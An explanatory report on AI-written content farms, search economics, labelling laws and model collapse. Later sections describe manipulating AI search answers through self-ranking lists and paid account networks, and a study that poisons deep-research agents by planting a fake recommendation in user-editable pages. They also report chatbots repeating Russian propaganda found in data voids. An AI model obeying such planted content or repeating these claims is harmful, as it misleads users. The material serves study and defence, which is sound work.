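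Google's rule on scaled content abuse depends on why someone published a page, which even a perfect detector can't show. Who owns a site and how it makes money are better evidence of that purpose. He and Govindan looked for sites that shared an AdSense account, so that the same person or company collects the advertising income. The largest group had 18 AI-written sites with over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author. Another 32 sites, built from identical code, carried no advertisements, but all linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to raise their search rankings.

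Of the AI-written sites with AdSense accounts, 17.3% shared an account with another site, compared with 8.8% of other sites. About a quarter of the groups that He and Govindan linked by shared accounts or affiliate tags also included sites that weren't mostly AI-written, so a shared owner doesn't prove that every site in a group is mostly AI-written.

Panda scored whole websites, so one bad article could count against everything on its site. Evidence of shared ownership extends this approach to networks, since one bad site can count against the owner's other sites. This could help detect operators who replace exposed sites with new domains, provided they keep the same advertising account or code.

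### Google's systems for finding networks

Google researchers described two systems of this kind in 2026, both designed to find networks of accounts that post mass-produced AI videos. Such networks can make endless variations on one video, and a filter that looks for copies misses these variations.

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two programs. One uses technical signals and patterns of behaviour to group accounts that probably belong to the same operator. The other looks for AI-made scripts and templates in those accounts' posts. If a high percentage of a group's accounts use the same templates, the system terminates all the accounts in the group. The researchers can adapt the system to a new video generator quickly because they retrain only a small add-on to the language model that classifies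 the content.

According to the abstract, the system shut down 50,000 clusters of channels, 130,000 channels in all, on a major video platform in six months. The clusters averaged only 2.6 channels each, so the system evidently caught many small operators. It also halved the amount of human review. However, the passages Search Engine Journal quotes from the paper mention "test data" and give no totals, which leaves some doubt about how much of this happened in regular use.

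*The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFE, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner, which automates investigations that people are too slow to carry out. One AI agent examines how the channels in a cluster are related. A second looks for unnatural patterns in when and where they are active, and a third checks their content against the wording and spirit of the platform's rules. A fourth agent weighs these findings and gives a verdict. The abstract reports that early use shortened investigations, but gives no figures for the time saved or for how often the verdicts were wrong.

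Neither paper shows its system at work in web search. Search Engine Journal suggested that Google could use similar methods against AI text, which is plausible but speculative. A search engine has less information and control than a video platform, which can see every login and upload and can close an account. A search engine can see what a site publishes and how it links to others, though Google may learn more if the owner uses AdSense. A search engine can remove a site from its results but not from the web.

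Google uses a system called SpamBrain in web search. In December 2022 Google said that SpamBrain could detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, so it looks at relationships between sites as well as their pages. Google has published little about how it works, and outsiders can't measure its error rates.

### Legal duties to mark AI text

If AI companies and publishers labelled AI text, search engines would have less need to detect it. The European Union's AI Act now requires some of this labelling. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), companies that supply AI systems must mark their output, including text, in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

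Publishers have a separate duty to clearly label AI text on matters of public interest, according to a European Commission announcement republished as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The duties are mandatory, although the code is voluntary. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, notes an exemption for text that a person has reviewed before publication. For the exemption to apply, the Act also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility for the text.

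China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to much of what they generate and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated even without one. Platforms therefore help enforce the rules, whereas the EU's marking and labelling duties fall on AI suppliers and publishers.

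A content farm can avoid or ignore many of these rules. A hidden label in a file disappears when someone copies the words onto a web page. A watermark in the choice of words survives copying, but rewording weakens it. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* says the code covers machine-readable marking "where technically feasible", which leaves room for argument over text. The publisher's duty probably doesn't cover headphone reviews or cleaning tips, since they are hardly matters of public interest. The duty more clearly covers AI news sites, but their operators can claim that someone reviewed each article, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

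A label could also cost a farm money, because readers may leave and advertisers may refuse to appear beside the article. A large fine would ruin a site that earns $280 a day, but only if a regulator could identify its owner and collect the money, perhaps from another country. Fines are a more serious threat to an established publisher with a known address and a magazine's reputation to protect. If such publishers obey the law and anonymous farms don't, unlabeled articles will include both human writing and the farms' AI text, and search engines will still need detectors to tell them apart.

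## Fewer clicks and a new target as search engines answer directly

A content farm funded by advertising earns money only when people open its pages. Since 2024 Google has answered many searches with an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages and that usually appears above the links. Someone who wants to remove a wine stain can read the steps there without opening a link. The pages that supplied the steps then earn nothing from that reader, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

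### How many clicks AI answers take

The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment that recruited 1,065 US desktop users of Google in January 2026. Participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For one group, the extension also removed AI Overviews and moved the links up to fill the gap, while a second group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have adjusted their behaviour to suit the experiment.

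Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 links to other sites, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it, a drop of 38%. With the overview, 72% of searches ended without any such click, compared with 54% without it. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The estimated loss was revised to 39.8% in June, according to PPC Land.

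Almost all the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In those cases, clicks on the first link fell by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions.

Across all searches, including those without an overview, the loss is roughly 15%. People didn't search more often when they had overviews, so extra searches didn't make up for the loss. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews for more searches. A third group, which had to use Google's chatbot-style AI Mode, visited even fewer sites, but many of its members quit or found ways around the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

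An earlier, non-experimental study by the Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the browsing records of about 900 American adults from March 2025. Spokes Wiki's *Pew Research — AI Overviews suppress clicks (neutral field study)* reports that people clicked on a result 8% of the time when there was an AI summary, about half the usual rate. Some of that gap could come from differences in the questions, since Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer.

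Google has said that total clicks to websites have held fairly steady, and that the lost clicks are mostly low-quality ones, where people would soon have come back to the search results. Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, a podcast with the two researchers, presents their result as a challenge to that view. It is only a partial challenge, because their April draft doesn't report how long people stayed on the sites they visited. But people without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, so they don't seem to have minded the extra clicks. Even a short visit also earns some money for a page funded by advertising.

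### Who can afford the loss

In the break-even inequality, an AI answer lowers the share of traffic left, much as a demotion does. If it takes 38% of a page's visits, the share left is 0.62, and the page must be able to attract 1/0.62, or about 1.6, times as many visits as before. At one cent a visit:

| Cost of the article | Actual visits needed to break even | Visits it must be able to attract if AI answers take 38% |
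|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 5 | 8 |
| $15 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| $300 | 30,000 | 48,400 |

The percentage drop in visits is the same for every article, but expensive articles have smaller profit margins to absorb it. Suppose a carefully researched article costs $300 to produce and could attract 40,000 visits. It makes a profit of $100 without AI answers and loses $52 with them. A 5-cent article that could attract 100 visits still brings in 62 cents with AI answers, about twelve times its cost.

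The 38% is an average, though, and AI farms may lose more. Many of their pages only restate what other sites have published, and an AI answer can fully replace them. If AI answers take over 95% of the visits, even the 5-cent article in this example loses money. A reporter's own investigation gives people more reason to click through. Agarwal and Sen hadn't yet compared different kinds of searches, so their draft doesn't show how large this difference is.

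However, the pages at the top of Google's results lost the most visits. Graphite's figures suggest that AI had written only about 3% of the articles ranked first, so most of the lost visits would have gone to pages that people wrote.

Many of the pages that AI Overviews cite depend on those visits for advertising income. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 61,212 links that overviews cited over 40 days and found advertisements on at least 50.6% of the pages. A third of the links were about sport. The researchers didn't measure how much traffic the pages lost.

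Publishers can look for readers outside search. AI news sites in France had already found a large audience in Google Discover, which doesn't depend on searches, and a newspaper with subscribers can rely on people who visit it directly. Blocking AI companies' crawlers doesn't seem to bring readers back. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimated that blocking them lowered traffic by about 7% at the 50 largest news publishers and by about 3% at the next 50, and raised it by about 2% at those ranked 101st to 500th. The margin of error for each estimate included zero.

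### Google as a competitor

In 2011, Google only listed the content farms' pages, and when it demoted a farm, the visits went to other sites on the same subject. Google now also writes text that competes with those pages, and its AI Overviews take visits from careful sites as well as poor ones.

This changes Google's conflict of interest. Demoting eHow cost Google some advertising income. AI Overviews cost it little on its own results page. People in both groups of the experiment clicked on about 0.02 advertisements per search there, although the experiment could have missed a small change. Google still loses its share of AdSense income when people don't visit a publisher's page, but the publisher loses the larger share and also paid for the article.

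Google still needs people to write the pages its model summarises. Articles like the $300 one in the example would disappear first, but they are also the most likely to contain something new, so a 5-cent rewrite can't replace them as a source.

### How a page gets into an answer

Someone who wants to influence readers, rather than show them advertisements, doesn't need a click. It is enough if the AI answer repeats the page's claim. A search assistant typically produces an answer in four steps:

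1. It turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. It collects pages from the results and selects those, or the passages in them, that best match the question.
3. It gives this text to a language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and lists some of the pages as sources.

One page can matter more in a direct answer than in a list of links. Few people would click on the eighth result, and those who did could see that a bicycle maker had written it. An AI assistant may read that page along with a dozen others and repeat its claim in the answer shown to everyone who asks. If the other pages don't cover the point, that page can supply the whole answer.

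The trade calls the work of getting into these answers generative engine optimisation (GEO). Like SEO, it can be harmless, such as stating clearly what a product does. For a seller who publishes articles to get recommended, the inequality becomes

answers read × increase in the chance of being named × profit per mention > cost of the articles

A company that publishes articles to get its product into a search engine's answers doesn't need visits or advertising revenue from them. If a bicycle maker earns $100 on each bicycle, one extra sale would pay for 2,000 articles at 5 cents each, although an agency that places them would also charge a fee.

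### Sellers who rank themselves first

The favourite format is the "best of" list, in which a company often puts its own product at the top. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) collected other people's measurements of such lists. In one, lists made up 43.8% of 26,283 pages cited by ChatGPT. *Is Google Getting Worse?* had examined the same kind of page in ordinary search results, where publishers wanted commissions.

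A false claim can get into an answer this way. A BBC journalist used similar tricks to have Google's AI name him the "best hot dog eating tech journalist", according to *Google ai search spam policy* (2026). This was an easy test because presumably no other page ranked tech journalists on hot dog eating, whereas a company selling accounting software has to compete with many other pages.

The lists may no longer work well for such companies. The SEO consultant Lily Ray tested 100 searches for business software. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Google's AI answers cited a list in which a company ranked itself first, 83% of those answers didn't recommend that company. Ray concluded in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026) that Google seems to separate the pages it cites from the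 companies it recommends. A company's list could then help the rivals it ranks below itself. The test didn't show how often Google would have recommended these companies if they had never published a list, and Ray works with companies that Google has demoted.

Indig also reports that Google began demoting sites built on such lists in January 2026, and that several software companies lost 29% to 49% of their search visibility within weeks. ChatGPT cited 30% fewer lists in January than in December, and more pages from Wikipedia and Reddit. In October, Google's John Mueller advised against such quick, low-effort tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch them (Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). A month later, Google used its marketing account to tell companies to stop publishing "top 10" lists, according to Southern (2026), in *Google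 Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*.

### A paid network in China

Some sellers pay an agency to publish the lists on other people's platforms. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated one network of accounts used for this by ordering two articles about a company that didn't exist. They looked up which other brands the accounts that published the articles promoted, then searched for those brands to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if, for example, it promoted several clients or shared titles with another account.

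Researchers found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms and estimated that 1,985 of them had published 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, the study's main platform, the typical account had nine followers. That is too few readers to support an advertising business, but these accounts published articles for search engines and AI assistants to find. Most of their clients sold ordinary things such as skincare and courses. On Bilibili, lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of the core accounts' promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

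The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. At least 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network's accounts. Counting every page that named the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%.

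This doesn't show that the articles worked, because assistants would have named some clients anyway. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often. But in the first set, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it, compared with 15% of other answers. Being mentioned on a page that assistants cite seems to matter more than publishing many articles, which would make volume less useful than it was to Demand Media.

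Starting in June 2024, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand, and many of them called it the "king" of a supposedly traditional ranking. Baidu's assistant repeated the ranking in two of three answers. But Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as the "king" and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

### The Pravda network and gaps in coverage

Propaganda publishers need readers and advertising even less. The Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian stories, had over 190 websites when a French government agency exposed it in February 2024. It published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which excludes the network from its model's training data. At 5 cents each, that many articles would cost $180,000, a small sum for a state. Investigators think the network mainly aimed to get into models' training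 data, but a chatbot that searches the web can also retrieve its articles directly.

Test results differ on how often this happens. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that the network was manipulating chatbots. In that small study, only 5% of answers made false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them, according to the researchers' article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*.

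They attributed the references to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for an invented battle may find only the sites that invented it. Riddle argued that this is compatible with NewsGuard's result, since propaganda does best on obscure subjects. If so, a test's result depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

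The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined chatbots' answers to 300 questions on subjects such as NATO and the war in Ukraine. Odessa Journal reports that 18% of the answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for questions worded to draw out propaganda.

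The highest figure comes from questions chosen to fall in data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. An answer can repeat a claim without endorsing it, for example by attributing it to the Russian defence ministry and adding that nobody has confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

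A study by the think tank Demos gives a similar figure for another Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported the organisation's claims, and 52% rebutted them. Another 31% used the claims without saying where they came from, so readers have no reason to be suspicious.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to stop chatbots from agreeing with their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with such sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before, perhaps because other sites had repeated them. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. A reliable article on the subject might help more, but news organisations rarely cover invented events, such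 as a battle that didn't happen.

### Google's rule and the difficulty of enforcing it

On 15 May 2026 Google added AI answers to the wording of its spam policies. The earlier definition, quoted by Search Engine Land, mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. The new definition also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026) noted that the change applied existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, links the new wording to a BBC investigation, but Google said it was already enforcing the policy.

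The penalty works best against a company that publishes misleading lists on its own site, but it works poorly against a false recommendation in a forum comment, because Google can't remove all of Reddit over one comment. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech on why manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

In the Cornell Tech paper *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI agents that run many searches and write a report. They asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that the public can edit or comment on made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and a few of these pages came up repeatedly for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 product-comparison questions.

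The researchers then simulated an attack by adding a short recommendation for an invented item, such as a restaurant, to one page in the agents' search results. They posted nothing on the web. The agents recommended the item in 22% to 37% of their reports. The test didn't cover Google's AI Overviews, and on a real forum a moderator might have deleted the text before any agent found it.

None of the defences they tested solved the problem cheaply:

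- Ignoring all pages that the public can edit stopped the attack, but also threw away useful advice. Measured report quality hardly fell, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubted that their measure could detect the loss.
- Filters for unusual wording did little better than chance. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so these filters would have removed real people's comments first. Binoculars, which He and Govindan had used to find AI-written sites, was among them.
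- Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a manipulated report differed very little from a clean one.

Other defences may work better. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that compares retrieved pages with one another. It reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. The survey also warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small publishers who honestly describe their own products, while a loose one favours whoever publishes the most.

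Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts behind the articles, because the articles can change quickly. In March 2026 a Chinese television programme showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product. The share of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026. Accounts were still posting for the same clients in the same weeks and copying titles between platforms, often within an hour. If an assistant treated such a group of accounts as a single source, 188 accounts praising one bicycle would count as one. A small shop describing its own bicycles would be unaffected, but this method would not stop a single planted comment on a trusted forum.

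## What AI text on the web does to later models

An article that no person reads can still influence a language model. Companies train these models to predict the next token in trillions of tokens, and Visokay and colleagues call the public web the largest source of that training text. About 24% of web pages now contain AI text, so new models learn partly from what earlier ones wrote. Whether that makes them worse depends on what gets past the training-data filters and how much new text people keep publishing.

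### Content farms in early training sets

Cheaply made web pages were in training data long before ChatGPT. C4, a training set that Meta used for its first Llama model, came from a single Common Crawl snapshot taken in 2019. The Washington Post published a searchable ranking of C4's domains in 2023. Google's patent site and Wikipedia ranked highest, but the list also included at least ten sites selling dumpsters, one of them in 183rd place. Those sites no longer seemed to be online, so they may have existed mainly to attract search traffic.

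No single content farm can have had much weight in C4. *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) reports that the Washington Post's site, ranked 11th, supplied 55 million tokens, or 0.04% of the total. Unless eHow was in the top ten, it supplied no more than that. The combined weight of all farms is harder to judge, because the list ranks more than 700,000 domains without identifying the farms.

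The people who built these training sets did filter them. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe several methods:

- C4's builders kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and dropped very short pages and pages with words from a banned list.
- The builders of CC-100 kept text that a simple language model, trained on Wikipedia, found predictable.
- For GPT-2, OpenAI took pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three.
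- For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out pages resembling the GPT-2 set, Wikipedia and books.

The first two methods work much like the spam filters of 2006, and a freelancer's article on wine stains would pass both. OpenAI's Reddit rule is closer to TrustRank because it relies on links that people chose, and it probably let in fewer such articles. The Mozilla Foundation criticised the filters used for popular versions of Common Crawl as simplistic, and said they often aimed to remove only pornography or leftover menu text.

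Penedo and colleagues found that even removing duplicates could leave the worse pages behind. When they built FineWeb, a training set of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, they at first removed every page that also appeared in a later snapshot. What remained of a 2013 snapshot was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages had probably stayed online and reappeared in later snapshots. The researchers then switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

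They then filtered FineWeb for quality with a method like the one in Google's 2008 patent, but with a language model instead of human raters. They had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small model to predict those ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. A test model trained on the filtered text got 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

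### Cheap articles in many languages

Translations provide better evidence of farm-like text in these snapshots. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of matching sentences in different languages that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl snapshots of 2017 to 2020. They merged pairs that shared a sentence, so "hello" with "hola" and "hello" with "olá" became one group of three. This produced a collection of 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

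Of these translated sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups covering at least three languages. Sentences in such groups make up a much smaller share of the whole web. In the snapshots, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences had a translation.

The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. A program that estimates translation quality gave an average score of 74.5 to sentences in two languages and 68.3 to those in eight or more, which suggests that software had translated most of the second group. Sentences in that group were also shorter and more predictable. When the researchers looked up 100 of them on the web, most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. They concluded that publishers had probably produced cheap articles in English and then translated them by machine, in both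 cases to earn advertising money.

A translation that costs nothing to make can be profitable with very few visits, so publishing one makes sense even in a language with few readers. Each translation also has more influence in such a language because there is less other text. In the ten languages with the least text in the collection, the average translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Much of the text used to train a model in one of these smaller languages may therefore be translated filler. Common Crawl may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because it follows links and pages often link to their own translations.

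### How a model can collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when successive generations of models learn from the output of earlier ones. In the simplest version, the first model learns from human text, and each later model learns only from text generated by the one before it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error in each generation: a finite sample leaves things out, the model can't represent everything in the sample, and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

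The effect of finite samples is easy to see in a model that learns only people's heights. It describes them with a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). The model estimates both from 10 people, invents 10 new heights from its curve, and passes only those to the next model, which calculates

new variance = sum of (height − average height)² / 9

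Averaged over many runs, this estimate is correct. But in most runs the variance shrinks, because the errors multiply from one generation to the next. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends up at 75% of its starting value. With 10 heights per generation, the typical variance falls by about 11% each generation, and after 20 generations it is about a tenth of the original. A standard deviation of 10 cm among real people would shrink to about 3 cm, and the model would almost never produce anyone very tall or very short. With 1,000 heights per generation, the same loss takes about 2,300 generations.

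Rare words and facts can be lost in a similar way. Suppose a fact appears once in a training set of a million sentences, and a model reproduces sentences exactly as often as it saw them. There is a 37% chance that the model's next million sentences leave the fact out, in which case no later model trained only on them can recover it. Real language models combine what they have learned, so they might still produce the fact, but it is much more likely to be lost than common knowledge.

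Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with a 2024 article in *Nature*. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the 2023 version of that work. Shumailov's team trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. The error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations mostly wrote more predictable text, but they also began to produce sentences the original model never would have.

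### Adding new text to old

In that experiment, each model's output replaced the earlier training text. On the web, the earlier text remains after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when AI text is added to the existing text instead.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. The error kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, so the experiment compared AI text with later generations of AI text and included no human writing.

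The researchers also derived exact formulas for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Each generation fits the weights, uses them to label T examples, and adds random noise. If the new labels replace the old ones, the error after n generations is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of weights. If the new examples are added to the old ones, the error is

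error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The second batch is only half of the data when it arrives, the third batch is a third, and so on. The i-th batch's noise therefore has only 1/i of its full effect on the weights, and because the error is squared, the i-th term in the sum is 1/i².

Part of the benefit comes simply from having more data. To check this, the researchers considered a middle case in which the data set grows but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which has no limit but rises slowly. As a multiple of the first model's error:

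| Generation | New replaces old | New replaces old, growing data set | New added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the old data prevents runaway error, but the hundredth model is still 63% worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also objects that a model trained on the accumulated mixture performs worse than one trained on real data alone. The result also varied with the type of model. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept the old data, and the model stopped drawing details such as glasses.

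The formulas hold for linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the optimistic result to a wide class of statistical models. The result holds even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as the number of samples grows slightly with the number of generations. But the paper constructs artificial cases, outside its assumptions, where models collapse almost at once even though all the old data is kept.

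### Whether a small share of AI text is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also studied linear regression, but looked at a single model learning from a mixture of real and synthetic data. When there is plenty of data, the synthetic part adds an error of about

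extra error = p² × mismatch

where p is the synthetic share and the mismatch measures how far the synthetic data's pattern is from the real one. More data doesn't reduce this error unless the synthetic share also shrinks. By "collapse" the researchers mean that the model stops improving, not that it breaks down.

The extra error can be very small. Suppose the mismatch is 1 and a model trained only on human text has an error of 0.01. Suppose also that this ordinary error halves whenever the training set doubles. With 1% AI text, the extra error is 0.0001, and the training set would have to grow a hundredfold before the ordinary error fell that low. With 24% AI text, the extra error is 0.058, almost six times the ordinary error, and adding more of the same mixture would hardly help. If AI text were much closer to human text, with a mismatch of 0.01, the extra error at 24% would be only 0.0006.

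Dohmatob et al. and Gerstgrasser et al. disagree mainly about the quality of the AI text. Dohmatob et al. hold the mismatch between AI text and real text fixed as the amount of data grows. In Gerstgrasser et al.'s formula, more examples per generation make every model more accurate, so the data it generates also gets closer to the truth. Newer models write better than those of 2023, but the articles the 2023 models wrote are still on the web.

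Researchers also use the word "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare cases. One team trained an image generator on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and said that accumulating data had avoided collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser paper, so his survey isn't a neutral judgement of the dispute, but the inconsistent definitions are a real problem.

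### Which assumptions fit the web

Training sets accumulate text over time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, and FineWeb combines web snapshots going back to 2013. The most alarming results therefore rest on an unrealistic assumption, that new text replaces all the old text. Site owners do replace some text when they rewrite their pages with AI, but older snapshots keep the earlier versions.

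The assumption that every model trains on all available text is also unrealistic, since builders select only a fraction of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilise when each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data, but nobody had proved this when they wrote.

They also calculated how long total collapse would take in a model that only counts how often things occur. That time, in generations, is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With today's training sets, it would be trillions. This answers the fear that models will become useless, but the rarest facts can disappear in the first few generations. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast.

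AI text on the web also differs from the random samples in these experiments because someone decided to publish it. A person who discards the worse drafts and corrects mistakes adds human judgement, while the owner of an automatic news site adds very little. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if all of it traces back to stable sources. A model that gets data from an unstable source, even through other models, collapses.

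### Tests on recent web text and synthetic data

In a blog post about FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked for signs of damage in actual web snapshots. They counted phrases typical of ChatGPT in each snapshot. Their frequency stayed about the same until early 2023, then rose steeply. Small models trained on the newer snapshots did not do drastically worse, and may even have done slightly better. The researchers warned that this might not hold for much larger models. The web also has far more AI text now than in 2024.

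Deliberate experiments show that the kind of AI text matters. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and AI text. One kind of AI text was web pages that a model had rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters that the model wrote from keywords and outlines taken from web pages.

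With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages on their own gave no advantage. Textbooks alone were notably worse than web text alone, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse. The researchers say theories of collapse predict this pattern. A mixture with one third textbooks was better than web text alone once the models had seen about 20 billion tokens.

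Many AI content farms also rewrite real pages, so some of their output might be less harmful than the name suggests. But Kang and colleagues compared rewrites with unfiltered web text, which includes a lot of junk that a rewrite can improve. A farm that rewrites a well-edited newspaper article has little to improve and can add mistakes. The experiment also covered only one generation, so it didn't test what happens when models rewrite rewrites.

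AI companies have begun to rewrite poor pages because their filters discard so much. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that the strictest filters remove 90% of the data, which leaves too little to train a model on 15 trillion tokens. They add rewritten text to make up some of the difference. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes better versions of pages that a filter has rejected as low-quality. An old content farm article that was rejected could therefore still enter a training set as a rewrite.

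### Whether quality filters favour AI text

Many filters for training data seem more likely to let AI text in than to keep it out. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that such a filter learns to tell a set of high-quality examples from ordinary web pages, and that the high-quality examples may come from a language model. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the builders of the widely used DCLM training set used AI-generated instructions and answers as good examples and raw web pages as bad ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) adds that the good examples also included popular Reddit posts. A filter trained this way may learn to rate text more highly when it sounds like a chatbot.

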